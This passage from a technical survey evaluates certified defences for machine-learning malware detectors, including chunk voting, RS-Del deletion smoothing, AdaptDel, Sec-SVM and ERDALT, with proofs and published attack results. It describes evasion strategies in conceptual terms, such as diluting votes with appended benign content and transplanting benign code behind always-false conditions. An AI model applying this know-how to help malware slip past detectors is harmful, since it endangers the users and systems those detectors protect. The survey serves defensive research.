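| All of these combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The attacks in the second row are of the type that worked very well against DRSM's larger windows. Aligning the sections seems worthwhile, although the smaller chunks also contribute.

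### Outvoting the malware

Using smaller chunks doesn't protect a majority vote against an attacker who appends harmless content. The example file keeps its 16 malicious votes, but each new window of 12,500 bytes can add a benign one. The certificate holds for 11 new windows, or 137,500 bytes, which leave the vote at 16 to 15 at worst. A twelfth can make a tie, and a thirteenth can make the file pass as benign. The median GAMMA attack in Huang and colleagues' experiments was large enough to add 168 windows, enough for a vote of 16 to 172.

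Gibert and colleagues describe this as a key vulnerability of their scheme. When they inserted at least as much harmless content as the file already contained, detection fell significantly. They had limited the size of the sections in their GAMMA test. No certificate is possible for a payload larger than the file, so the 93.4% certified in the table shows that the payloads stayed well below the size of most files. Gibert and colleagues point out that the defence at least forces attackers to use a large payload, whereas a few hundred bytes can be enough against ordinary detectors. This is true, but attackers can easily make a file larger.

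Voting can also fail without any attack on the detector. If someone hides a small malicious component inside a large legitimate installer, most chunks are harmless, so the majority vote can be wrong. Saha and colleagues note a related weakness in their own method, which gives a window of plain data the same weight as the header, even though headers usually carry more evidence.

A detector could avoid dilution by flagging any file with at least a fixed number of chunks classified as malicious. Appended chunks can't remove a malicious vote, so the rule would be monotone in the same sense as the addition-only detectors, and an attacker couldn't evade it by adding any amount of content after the existing sections. But long harmless programs would be more likely to cause false alarms because they have more chunks that could be misclassified.

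Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested chunk voting in *EXE-Bench*, with attacks that included very large payloads. They trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 EMBER programs and attacked 5,000 malicious files with header rewrites, insertions and GAMMA, with no penalty on payload size. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against edit distance, scaled so that 1 is perfect. The curve extends to the largest change in the experiment, so large payloads account for most of the area. The table compares four networks that read raw bytes with versions of the same networks that vote over fixed chunks.

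| Network | F1, ordinary | F1, chunk voting | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, chunk voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Voting made two networks more robust and two less robust. The voting versions also had an easier test, because attacking them directly took too much computation and Ponte and colleagues instead reused files made to fool other detectors. Vote dilution is a plausible cause of the poor scores, though Ponte and colleagues don't isolate it. BBDnn reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so content that an attacker adds further back cannot affect it, which may explain why it did so well without voting. A decision-tree model on EMBER features scored 0.80, better than every byte-based detector in the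 benchmark. Voting over chunks took about a hundredth of a second per file with MalConv, compared with more than a second and a half for smoothing by random deletion.

### Attackers who change more than one place

Huang and colleagues object that certificates for overwritten content don't cover attackers who insert or delete content, which matters especially for malware. A perturbation set that allows changes to only one contiguous block is even narrower. Of the nine attacks that Saha and colleagues ran, only the append attack and the partial rewrite of the DOS header clearly change a single block.

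The counting argument covers more than these two, however. The attacker may overwrite the block with anything, including some of the original bytes, so several small edits count as one block if they lie close together. Edits to header fields can be scattered over a thousand bytes and still touch at most two windows of 12,500. The certificate limits only the number of windows touched, wherever they are. The example file is certified for any changes within five windows, which could mean 50,001 bytes in one place or five single bytes far apart. With 489 small chunks and a vote of 391 to 98, the certificate would cover changes to any 146 single bytes in the file, as long as the attacker only overwrites. Small chunks therefore work better against scattered edits as well as long blocks.

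Disp remains outside the set in most cases because it can change nearly every chunk of code. Any tool that rewrites the whole program, such as a packer, is also outside the set. Deletions aren't certified either. If an attacker removes bytes from the middle of a section, the rest of the section shifts forward, which changes even chunks the attacker didn't edit. Removing a whole section would be easier to certify against. With aligned sections, the defender loses at most one vote for each chunk removed, and the proof for insertions could be extended to cover this case. Gibert and colleagues don't extend it, perhaps because malware can seldom run with a section missing.

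## Certifying against a limited number of byte edits

Chunk voting cannot certify against an attacker who deletes bytes in the middle of a section, and it handles insertions only where it can realign the file around them. Both problems arise because the method compares files position by position, so a single inserted byte can alter every chunk behind it. The Levenshtein distance counts the same insertion as one edit. The perturbation set built on this distance is the Levenshtein ball of radius r around a file x,

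N_r(x) = {x′ : lev(x, x′) ≤ r}.

The perturbation set for a file x contains every file that an attacker can make from x with at most r single-byte edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) anywhere in the file.

### Deleting 99.5% of the file

Huang and colleagues propose RS-Del, which smooths a detector by random deletion. It makes each copy of a file by deleting each byte independently with probability p and closing the gaps. A MalConv network classifies each copy, and RS-Del labels the file by a vote over the results.

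With p = 0.995, a copy of the 250,000-byte example file keeps about 1,250 bytes in their original order. Adjacent bytes in the copy were on average about 200 bytes apart in the file, and only about six pairs were adjacent in both, so the base classifier has almost no chance of recognising an instruction or a line of text. Each of MalConv's 500-byte windows contains bytes spread across roughly 100,000 bytes of the program.

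A method that only deletes bytes can protect against inserted and substituted ones. If the attacker inserts one byte, the method deletes it from 99.5% of the copies, and those copies are exactly what the original file would have produced. Randomized ablation wouldn't have this effect because it masks bytes in place, so the inserted byte would still shift everything after it.

### The longest common subsequence

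Suppose the attacker turns *x* into *x′* by inserting *a* bytes, deleting *d* and substituting *s*. Let *μ* be the probability that a random copy of *x* gets a vote of "malicious". The proof finds a lower bound on the same probability for *x′* using their longest common subsequence *z*, the longest sequence that both files can be reduced to by deleting bytes. At most *s* + *d* bytes of *x* lie outside *z*.

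Some copies keep only bytes of z, and the detector can produce each of them from either file. Since x′ is a − d bytes longer than x, the detector has to delete a − d more bytes from x′ to get the same copy. Each extra deletion multiplies the probability by p, so the detector is p^(a − d) times as likely to produce the copy from x′ as from x.

The detector deletes everything in x outside z with probability at least p^(s + d). All other copies of x together have probability at most 1 − p^(s + d), so even if every one of them gets a malicious vote, at least μ − 1 + p^(s + d) of the malicious share comes from copies that x′ can also produce. Carrying that share over to x′ gives Corollary 6 of Huang and colleagues, written here in terms of the attacker's own edits:

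malicious share of x′ ≥ p^(a − d) · (μ − 1 + p^(s + d)).

The bound assumes that every copy of x′ containing a foreign byte gets a benign vote. This is pessimistic, but it makes the result independent of the base classifier.

To certify a radius r, the certifier needs the worst mix of r edits. A substitution is the most damaging edit, since it removes an old byte and adds a new one but counts only once. With r substitutions the bound is μ − 1 + p^r. The verdict is safe as long as this is at least ν, the share of votes needed to flag a file, which is normally one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius

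r* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

If the attacker can make only one kind of edit, the bound becomes simpler and the radius changes. The table uses p = 0.995, μ = 0.99 and ν = 0.5.

| Edits available to the attacker | Lower bound on the malicious share after r edits | Certified number of edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any mix, or substitutions only | μ − 1 + p^r | 134 |
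| Insertions only | μ · p^r | 136 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ) / p^r | 780 |

The insertion bound is 136 because one more insertion would take the malicious share of votes below half. After 136 insertions, a copy loses all the inserted bytes with probability 0.995^136, or about 50.6%. The classifier votes malicious on 99% of those copies, which leaves a malicious share of 50.07%.

Deletions do less harm because some copies of the original file already lack the deleted bytes. With 780 bytes deleted, such copies make up about 2% of all copies of the original. The original's 1% of benign votes could all come from these copies, so the benign share for the altered file is at most about 49.9%.

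The detector therefore tolerates nearly six times as many deletions as insertions. Malware detection needs the opposite, because attackers can add bytes more easily than they can delete them. Smoothing over Android features with two noise rates has the same weakness. The limit on deletions also depends on how many bytes the attacker has inserted. After 100 insertions, for example, the guarantee covers up to 570 deletions.

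Huang and colleagues list these radii the other way round, with the large one under insertions and the small one under deletions. Their definition of the ball counts the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so a byte the attacker inserted counts as a deletion. But their description of the attacker counts edits from the original to the altered file. A reader who applied that description to the listed radii would conclude that the certificate covers 780 inserted bytes, when the proof covers only 136. The Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions, so this doesn't affect the main results.

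### What limits the radius

With unanimous votes (μ = 1) and p = 0.995, the formula gives 138 bytes, the largest possible certificate at this deletion rate. The detector estimates μ from 4,000 votes, and if all of them agree, the lower confidence bound is 0.99925, which certifies 137 bytes. Huang and colleagues report a median radius of 137 bytes, so the votes were close to unanimous for at least half of their test files, and a more confident base classifier could hardly have improved those certificates.

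Deleting more of the file enlarges the radius but gives the base classifier fewer bytes to work with. The largest possible radius is about 0.69/(1 − p), and a copy of a file with n bytes keeps (1 − p)·n of them. As a share of the file, the largest radius is therefore about 0.69 divided by the number of bytes kept. A classifier that receives 1,250 bytes can certify at most about 0.055% of the file. Certifying 1% of the file would leave it about 69 bytes per copy, and certifying 10% would leave it about 7.

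This is why the method can't cover the largest attacks. The median GAMMA attack added 2.1 million bytes, and a detector certified against that many insertions would keep on average less than a tenth of one byte of the example file. Chunk voting avoids this trade-off for contiguous changes, since a long block touches few chunks, but a Levenshtein certificate has to allow for edits scattered over the whole file.

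The next table gives accuracy and median certified radius at several deletion rates. The third column shows the deletion rate applied to the example file. The Sleipnir2 dataset combines malicious files from the public collection VirusShare with harmless files from a Windows 7 machine on which the researchers had installed over 300 packages. The VTFeed dataset contains files that users submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020.

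| Dataset | Deletion rate | Bytes kept of 250,000 | Accuracy | Median radius, bytes | Median radius, share of file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 250,000 | 98.9% | none | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 25,000 | 97.1% | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 7,500 | 97.4% | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 2,500 | 98.1% | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 1,250 | 96.5% | 137 | 0.0555% |
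| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 250 | 83.7% | 688 | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 250,000 | 98.9% | none | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 7,500 | 92.1% | 22 | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 2,500 | 86.9% | 68 | 0.0122% |

On Sleipnir2, Huang and colleagues consider a deletion rate of 99.5% a good compromise. At that rate the detector has a certified accuracy of 91% against 128 edits. Its accuracy is 96.5%, down from 98.9% for the undefended network. Nearly all of that loss is missed malware, because they set every detector's threshold so that it flags 0.5% of harmless files. The smoothed network missed 6.8% of malicious files, compared with 1.8% for the undefended one.

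The VTFeed results are much worse. At the same 0.5% false alarm rate, an accuracy of 86.9% implies that the detector misses or abstains on about a quarter of the malware. At a deletion rate of 99%, the detector's certified radius can't exceed 68 bytes, so its certified accuracy against 128 edits is zero. The researchers didn't test higher rates on VTFeed. The dataset's terms of use kept the files off their computing cluster, and certifying the test set on a local server at a rate of 97% took 500 hours.

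It is surprising that a detector can work at all on half a percent of each file. Huang and colleagues suggest that 1,000 copies together include almost the whole file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9%. That is true at 99.5%, where a given byte appears in at least one copy with probability 99.3%, but at 99.9% the probability is only 63%. They also suggest that the task may be easy on these datasets because some signals, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value, survive deletion. This seems more convincing, particularly for Sleipnir2, where the harmless and malicious files come from different sources and may differ in many ways unrelated to malice. An attacker willing to add a lot of bytes can also easily change file size and byte frequencies.

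### Deletion against masking

No earlier method certified malware detectors against edit distance, so Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with randomized ablation, which replaces randomly chosen bytes with a mask value and certifies only against substitutions. When RS-Del deleted the same share of each file that randomized ablation masked, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

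The difference between the formulas accounts for little of this lead. RS-Del's bound is provably at least as good when the vote shares are equal, but the difference is negligible on a long file. For the example file, with 99.5% of the bytes hidden and μ = 0.99, both methods certify 134 substitutions.

The advantage more likely comes from training. With 99.5% of the bytes masked, the ablation model learned slowly and settled at a higher error, even after the researchers limited the size of its updates. Deletion also shortens the input, which makes it faster to process. With 99% of the bytes deleted or masked, one pass through the training data took 329 seconds for the deletion model and 1,788 for the ablation model. For a 1 MB file, voting over 1,000 copies took about 9 seconds with deletion and 16 with ablation. Most of that time went into making the copies, which the researchers did on an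 ordinary processor with code they describe as unoptimized.

RS-Del certifies up to 134 edits, whether they are all substitutions or also include insertions and deletions. A defender with a byte-based detector therefore has little reason to prefer ablation.

### Counting instructions instead of bytes

Byte edits are a small unit for an attacker who works with whole instructions. The instruction that reserves 92 bytes of stack space in an ordinary Windows program is three bytes long, so replacing it with a different instruction can take three edits. RS-Del can use whole instructions as units instead. A disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable instructions, splits up the program's code, and the smoothing then deletes whole instructions. Bytes that don't belong to any instruction remain separate units. The proof is the same because it applies to any sequence.

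Huang and colleagues measured 96.8% accuracy and a median radius of 137 units on Sleipnir2 with 99.5% of the units deleted. Each unit may hold several bytes, so this certificate covers somewhat larger changes to code than the byte-level one, at about the same accuracy.

The gain is modest for attacks that move a lot of code. If instructions average three or four bytes, moving a 10,000-byte function takes roughly 5,000 to 7,000 instruction edits, which is still far outside the radius. The certificate also counts edits in the disassembler's output, and some malware contains code designed to confuse disassemblers. Changing a few bytes could make the disassembler divide a long stretch of code into different instructions, which would count as many edits.

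### Requiring fewer malicious votes

Since attackers gain little from getting a harmless file flagged, Huang and colleagues let the designer lower ν, the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file. If 5% is enough, an attacker needs more than 95% of the votes to be benign. When the attacker can only insert bytes, each halving of ν adds about 138 bytes to the certificate at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

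Lowering ν alone would make the smoothed detector flag many harmless files, so the researchers also made the base classifier require stronger evidence before voting malicious. They adjusted this requirement until the detector again flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The table gives the results on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

| Malicious votes needed | Missed malware | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, harmless files |
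| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

Compared with a simple majority, a 5% threshold makes the median radius for malicious files four times as large, and the detector misses no more malware. Only harmless files lose protection. This looks like the best setting in the table, and these results give no reason to prefer a simple majority for malware detection.

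Going below 5% adds almost nothing. In theory the radius could reach 918 bytes at 1%, but that requires unanimous votes, and the votes are no longer unanimous with the stricter base classifier. The median radius of 582 bytes corresponds to about 96% of votes for the malicious class.

A radius of 578 bytes easily covers typical changes to header fields, but the median Disp attack changed about 30 times as much.

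### Attacks inside and outside the radius

To show that a radius of 128 bytes is useful, Huang and colleagues examine YARA, a widely used tool that flags files matching hand-written rules. They ran a commercial vendor's rule set on a sample of VTFeed and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could defeat most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits, whereas the smoothed detector's verdict provably survives that many edits on files with a large enough certified radius.

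The comparison favours smoothing only against an attacker who makes small edits. It shows that signatures are fragile, which was one of the original reasons for using machine learning, but not that attackers who face a learned detector would stop at 128 bytes. A file may also match several rules, and then the attacker has to break all of them.

Direct tests are more informative. The researchers attacked both the smoothed and the undefended detectors with the five published methods above. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, ran each attack five times per file, and counted an attack on a file as successful if any run changed the verdict to benign. They ran Disp twice, once for an attacker who knows the network's internals and once for an attacker who receives only its scores. To save computation, they set the smoothed detector to delete 97% of the bytes and take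 100 votes per query. At that deletion rate, the median certified radius is 22 bytes.

The table gives the share of files that evaded detection.

| Attack | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDOS (old DOS header) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HField (header fields) | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Disp, scores only | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
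| Disp, informed attacker | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack, informed attacker | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA, scores only | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the header attacks are small enough for a 137-byte certificate to cover typical cases, and they hardly worked even against the undefended network, so this experiment can't show how much the certificate adds. Saha and colleagues got about half of the files past an ordinary MalConv by rewriting the old DOS header, which is better evidence that small edits matter.

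The Disp results are encouraging because smoothing reduced the informed attack's success by 17 to 20 percentage points, even though the attack's changes lie far outside the certified set. But the results are still poor, since more than half of the files evaded detection.

In two cases smoothing made the detector easier to evade. On Sleipnir2, Slack's success rate rose from 57.9% against the undefended detector to 85.3% against the smoothed one. On VTFeed, GAMMA's rose from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues suspect that both attacks add so much material that it obscures the signs of malice.

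This explanation is plausible for GAMMA. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB from harmless programs to the example file, about 89% of the bytes in every random copy come from those programs. An ordinary MalConv keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, so a suspicious stretch of code can still affect the classification however much other content surrounds it. Deletion breaks up that stretch and mixes its remains with the added content. Slack changes a much smaller part of the file, and its opposite effects on the two datasets are harder to explain.

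GAMMA's 54.1% success rate on Sleipnir2 also makes the defence look stronger than it is. The researchers repeated the tests with files that the attacks had produced against the undefended network. Nearly all of these transferred attacks failed against the smoothed detector. Slack, for example, succeeded with only 2.9% of the Sleipnir2 files. But GAMMA's files evaded the detector 99.6% of the time, and an attacker can choose whichever method works better. Smoothing by deletion offered no protection on either dataset against large additions of harmless content.

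Gibert and colleagues criticise RS-Del for the same reason, arguing that a radius of 128 is too small to cover strong published attacks, which change thousands of bytes. They also tested it on BODMAS with an attack that places 10,000 bytes at the end of the file and in gaps. RS-Del built on MalConv detected 73.8% of the altered malware, compared with 85.0% for an undefended MalConv. RS-Del also did worse than no defence with the two other networks they tried.

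Those figures are weak evidence about RS-Del as its designers intended it. Gibert and colleagues deleted 3% of the bytes and cite the original paper for this setting, but that paper's attack tests deleted 97%. At a 3% deletion rate, the formula certifies zero bytes, because a single inserted byte survives in 97% of the copies. The base classifier in their test received nearly complete files with small random gaps, so the experiment measured a different defence. Their objection to the size of the radius does not depend on this experiment and still holds.

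### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

RS-Del uses one deletion rate for all files, which suits few of them. At a rate of 99.5%, a 10 KB program keeps about 50 bytes, probably too few to classify it, while a 2 MB program keeps about 10,000, which may be more than the classifier needs. The maximum certified radius is 138 bytes for both.

A successor by members of the same group, from Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, makes the rate depend on length. For an input of length n, the main version deletes each element with probability

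max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

so a long input keeps about k elements however long it is, and the floor p_min stops short inputs from ending up with a radius of zero.

A deletion rate that rises with file length needs a new proof, because an attacker who lengthens a file also raises the rate, and the altered file then no longer produces the shared copies in the same proportions as the original. How much a copy's probability changes depends on how many elements it keeps. The new proof sorts the shared copies by that number and assigns the malicious votes to the copies whose probability falls the most, which is the worst case for the defender. When the deletion rate is constant, the result typically differs from RS-Del's by less than one in ten million. When the rate depends only on length, the certificate depends only on the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions the attacker made, so the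 certifier can check every combination at each radius.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs by length. For each group, it searches for the number of kept elements that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a chosen level.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on four text classification tasks, including spam detection and the recognition of unreliable news, with texts averaging 134 to 270 words. The mean certified radius was, on average, more than 50% larger than with deletion at a fixed rate of 90%. The median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, though the radii themselves grew far less. On one dataset, the mean radius rose from 4.9 words to 10.7, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.1%. The gains were largest for long texts.

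The AdaptDel paper doesn't test its method on malware, where lengths vary much more than in the texts it uses. If the method kept about 1,250 bytes of each file, the largest possible radius for a 2 MB program would rise from 138 to roughly 1,100 bytes. The radius for a 10 KB program would drop to about 5 bytes, unless the floor on the deletion rate applied. Both radii are about 0.055% of the file, because the number of bytes kept determines that share. Adapting the rate gives large files a more useful certificate, but an attacker who doubles the size of a file is still far outside the certified radius.

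In other recent work that doesn't use edit distance, Giri and colleagues also smooth MalConv, but add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the bytes. When 40% of a file's bytes were randomly corrupted, the smoothed network classified 94.8% of files correctly and the ordinary one 65.5%. Random corruption is far easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, and noise on the vectors doesn't lead to an edit-distance certificate, because inserting one byte shifts every later vector.

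A method by Rocamora and colleagues certifies edit distance without voting, by limiting how quickly a convolutional network's output can change. Huang and colleagues report that the method's accuracy and certified guarantees are significantly lower than those of smoothing by deletion, even though it might seem a natural fit for MalConv, which is a convolutional network.

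## Whether feature-level certificates hold when the program itself is changed

Unlike certificates over bytes, those for feature-based detectors cover vectors or sets of strings, which an attacker can change only by editing the program. The guarantee reaches programs if every change T available to the attacker satisfies

φ(T(P)) ∈ N(φ(P)),

where P is the original program, φ the feature extractor and N(φ(P)) the certified set around the original features. This is the containment condition for an extractor. It depends on the extractor and the attacker's tools. The classifier plays no part in it, so a defender can't repair a failure with more votes or better training.

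A single program whose features leave the set after an available edit disproves the condition, so proving it requires an argument that covers every program and every edit. A theorem in the formalization that Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019 and extended in a 2025 journal version seems to supply this argument. According to the theorem, an evasive program exists only if an evasive feature vector exists under the feature-space constraints Ω. So if a certificate rules out every evasive vector that Ω allows, no program can evade the detector.

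The proof works because Pierazzi and colleagues derive Ω, the set of allowed feature changes, from Γ, the limits on what the attacker can do to actual programs. Any program change that Γ allows then produces a feature change that Ω allows, and the theorem assumes this. A designer who picks Ω for convenience can't use the theorem. Grosse and colleagues, for example, limited their simulated Android attacker to 20 changed features, but nothing about Android apps enforces that limit.

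### What an edit drags along

Γ has the four parts listed earlier for the ideal perturbation set: available transformations, preserved behaviour, plausibility and resistance to preprocessing. Defenders can use preprocessing to reduce the attacker's options. For instance, stripping unused permissions before extracting features removes Grosse and colleagues' additions to the Android manifest.

The same constraints also force an attacker to change more features than planned. To add a particular system call to an app, the attacker has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and the extractor may record those too. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered program as x + δ* + η, where x is the original vector, δ* is the change the attacker wanted, and η contains the side-effect features. Since the attacker didn't plan η, it can raise or lower the malware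 score. The same piece of code can also have different side effects in two programs, so in general nobody can compute η exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack transplants code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Each piece is built around one feature that the detector treats as a sign of harmless software, and it includes the code that feature needs. A condition that is always false, but hard for static analysis to resolve, keeps the new code from running. Pierazzi and colleagues collected pieces for the 500 features with the strongest benign weights and inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to see which strings it added. They discarded pieces whose strings together looked malicious, which can happen even when the central feature looks harmless.

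They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, trained two linear detectors on a random two-thirds of them, and tested on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. The detectors were the original Drebin classifier and Sec-SVM, which limits the size of every weight so that an attacker has to alter more features to change the score. Some attacks stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless, while others continued until the app's score was as safe as that of a typical harmless app.

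| Detector | Malware flagged before the attack | Where the attack stops | Altered apps that the tool could build | Built apps that evaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 5,330 (89.6%) | When the verdict flips | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | 5,330 (89.6%) | At a typical harmless score | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 4,108 (69.0%) | When the verdict flips | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 4,108 (69.0%) | At a typical harmless score | 73.3% | 100% |

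Pierazzi and colleagues exclude failed builds from their success rate because they attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool. That is reasonable for testing whether evasion is possible, but an attacker using this tool would have failed on between a tenth and a quarter of the apps. They also checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, which is a weak test of whether the malicious behaviour survived.

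### One transplant against a budget

Sec-SVM caps its weights, which gives it a small certificate. If no weight exceeds 0.25 in absolute value, then changing r binary features lowers the score by at most 0.25 · r, so an app that scores 10 above the threshold keeps its verdict under any 39 changes. This is a valid proof against a limited number of feature additions and removals, and it is stronger than many that smoothing provides.

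According to Pierazzi and colleagues, evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 feature changes on average, but this didn't protect the detector, because the transplants brought in as many features as the attacker needed. The apps that evaded it differed little from those that evaded the plain Drebin classifier on statistics such as the number of permissions or the amount of code. Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates how hard an attack is.

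A single edit can exceed the certificate for the example app with 60 strings. With noise that has separate deletion and addition rates, the certificate covers 3 additions, or 1 addition with 16 removals. Suppose that a transplanted piece carries eight strings, of which the attacker wanted only one, and that the app already has two of the eight. The edit then adds six strings, twice what the certificate allows.

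Raising the budget to cover such attacks would ruin the detector. To certify 50 additions with the same rate of false strings and 99% of votes malicious, the noise would have to delete about 97% of the app's strings instead of 80%. An average copy would then contain about two of the original 60 strings and about ten false ones.

Side effects of this kind don't affect an addition-only certificate, such as the one for MalSets. If S is the app's set of strings and o is the set that a transplanted piece brings, the altered app has the strings S ∪ o, which contains S however many strings o has. Herzog and colleagues define o to include the side-effect features, so the proof holds even though the attacker can't control them. Side effects can raise the malware score of a monotone detector but not lower it.

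The table compares the two sets on four edits to the example app, assuming that the detector uses all the strings involved. The numbers of changed strings are invented.

| Edit | Change in the app's strings | Addition-only set | Limited budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one unused permission | 1 added | Inside | Inside |
| Transplant one piece of code | 6 added | Inside | Outside |
| Replace one system call with an equivalent throughout the app | 1 added, 1 removed | Outside | Inside |
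| Rename 20 components | 20 added, 20 removed | Outside | Outside |

Neither the addition-only set nor the budget that also covers removals contains the other. A defender who worries mostly about transplants should prefer the addition-only set.

### When adding code does not give a union

The union formula holds only if every string in S survives when the app is rebuilt and its features are extracted again. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that merging two programs can require extra steps, such as resolving duplicate names and normalizing resource names. If the tool resolves a clash by renaming the malware's component instead of the transplanted one, a string in S disappears. An extractor that stops after a time limit could also lose strings when an app grows. In both cases, the altered app may fall outside the certified set even though the attacker only added code.

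Herzog and colleagues' 0% evasion rate doesn't show whether certificates hold when the program itself is changed, because their experiment added the recorded strings to each app's feature set without rebuilding the app. Pierazzi and colleagues did rebuild their apps and checked that each one still evaded detection, but the detectors they attacked weren't monotone. A defender could test whether altered apps keep their original strings by rebuilding a sample of them and extracting the strings again. Failures seem likely to be rare, and the defender may be able to fix some of them in the extractor.

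Transplanting malicious code into a harmless app is a more serious problem than the reverse. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest evading monotone detectors this way, using a small amount of malicious code, but leave it to future work. The resulting app contains the inserted code's strings but may lack most of the original malware's other strings, so a certificate for that malware doesn't cover it. PDF attackers already do something similar when they hide a malicious script in a harmless document.

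The addition-only proof can still help here if the detector flags the inserted code on its own. Any app that contains this code has at least the same strings, so a monotone detector must flag that app too. Designers therefore have a reason to check whether their detector recognises the malicious part of a program on its own.

For Windows programs, unions describe changes to only part of the feature vector. Herzog and colleagues note that the set of imported functions is one block of that vector, alongside byte histograms and header values. Adding an import enlarges the set but also changes the other blocks, where some entries can decrease. A guarantee that covers only additions to the import block therefore doesn't extend to a detector that uses the whole vector.

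### Learning combinations that an attacker can't lower

Replacing a call is the simplest edit that defeats an addition-only certificate. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker replacing a call to CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. The detector counts calls to both functions, so the CreateFile count falls by 1 and the CreateFileEx count rises by 1. They call the resulting change in the feature vector, φ(T(P)) − φ(P), a perturbation vector. Here it is (−1, +1) with zeros everywhere else.

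Suppose a monotone detector gives CreateFile a weight of 2 and CreateFileEx a weight of 0.5, and flags any program that scores at least 5. Malware with three CreateFile calls scores 6. If the attacker replaces all three with CreateFileEx calls, it scores 1.5 and is not flagged. If the detector instead uses the total number of calls to either function, the total stays at 3 and the replacement does not change the score.

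ERDALT, a method from Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer multiplies the feature vector by a matrix L, and a monotone network then turns the result into a malware score. Training minimizes the classification error plus two penalties. One applies when L turns a known perturbation vector into an output with a negative entry. The other grows as L moves away from a diagonal matrix, which would pass each feature through separately.

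Proposition 3 states when this gives a guarantee. Let Δ be the set of all perturbation vectors that the attacker's transformations can cause in any program. If Δ is finite and known during training, ERDALT is robust. An attack is a chain of transformations, and each step adds some vector δᵢ from Δ to the features. Because the first layer is linear, its output changes by

L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ).

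Every term is non-negative, so no entry of the output decreases, and the monotone network's score can't fall. This holds for any number of steps, so the guarantee needs no perturbation budget. Unlike the addition-only certificate, it can also cover substitutions.

If a combination has weight a for CreateFile and b for CreateFileEx, it changes by b − a each time an attacker replaces CreateFile with CreateFileEx. It is safe if b is at least a. If the attacker can also make the reverse replacement, the weights must be equal. In general, the layer has to ignore any change that the attacker can make in both directions.

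### Finite and known

The proof assumes that L(δ) is non-negative for every δ in Δ, but training only penalizes violations. A designer can easily close this gap by multiplying each known vector by L after training and checking the signs. The assumptions about Δ itself are harder to satisfy.

Gimenez and colleagues justify a finite Δ by assuming that a transformation's effect on the features doesn't depend on the program. The assumption holds for the two call counts, but it conflicts with what Pierazzi and colleagues say about transplanted code, whose side effects can differ from program to program. With yes-or-no features and a fixed collection of pieces to transplant, Δ would still be finite but large, since a string contributes 0 instead of 1 if the program already has it.

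The assumption fails for features that are proportions. In the example of slashes in readable text, adding 3,000 characters lowered the share of slashes by 6 percentage points. In a program with ten times as much text and the same share of slashes, the same addition lowers it by about 1.8 points. The perturbation vector changes with the length and mix of the text, so no finite list contains every possible vector.

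The proof doesn't strictly need a finite set of perturbations. A layer that maps two vectors to non-negative outputs does the same for their sum and for any positive multiple, so a finite list of directions can cover infinitely many perturbations. But this doesn't help with proportions. If a weighted combination of character shares is higher for one text than for another, an attacker can move the higher value towards the lower one by adding text like the second to the first. The layer could compensate by adding a feature that always grows, such as text length, but length would then tend to outweigh the proportions.

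Knowing Δ is also a practical problem. Gimenez and colleagues learned it from the same 1,033 altered programs they used to select features, so they describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified. They tested it like their other detectors, with eight attacks on 200 flagged malicious files. The table gives their results on the EMBER features. Adversarial training means adding the altered programs to the training data, and the selected features are those whose values did not fall in any of the 1,033 examples.

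| Model | AUC | Files not evaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network without the linear layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer without monotonicity | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
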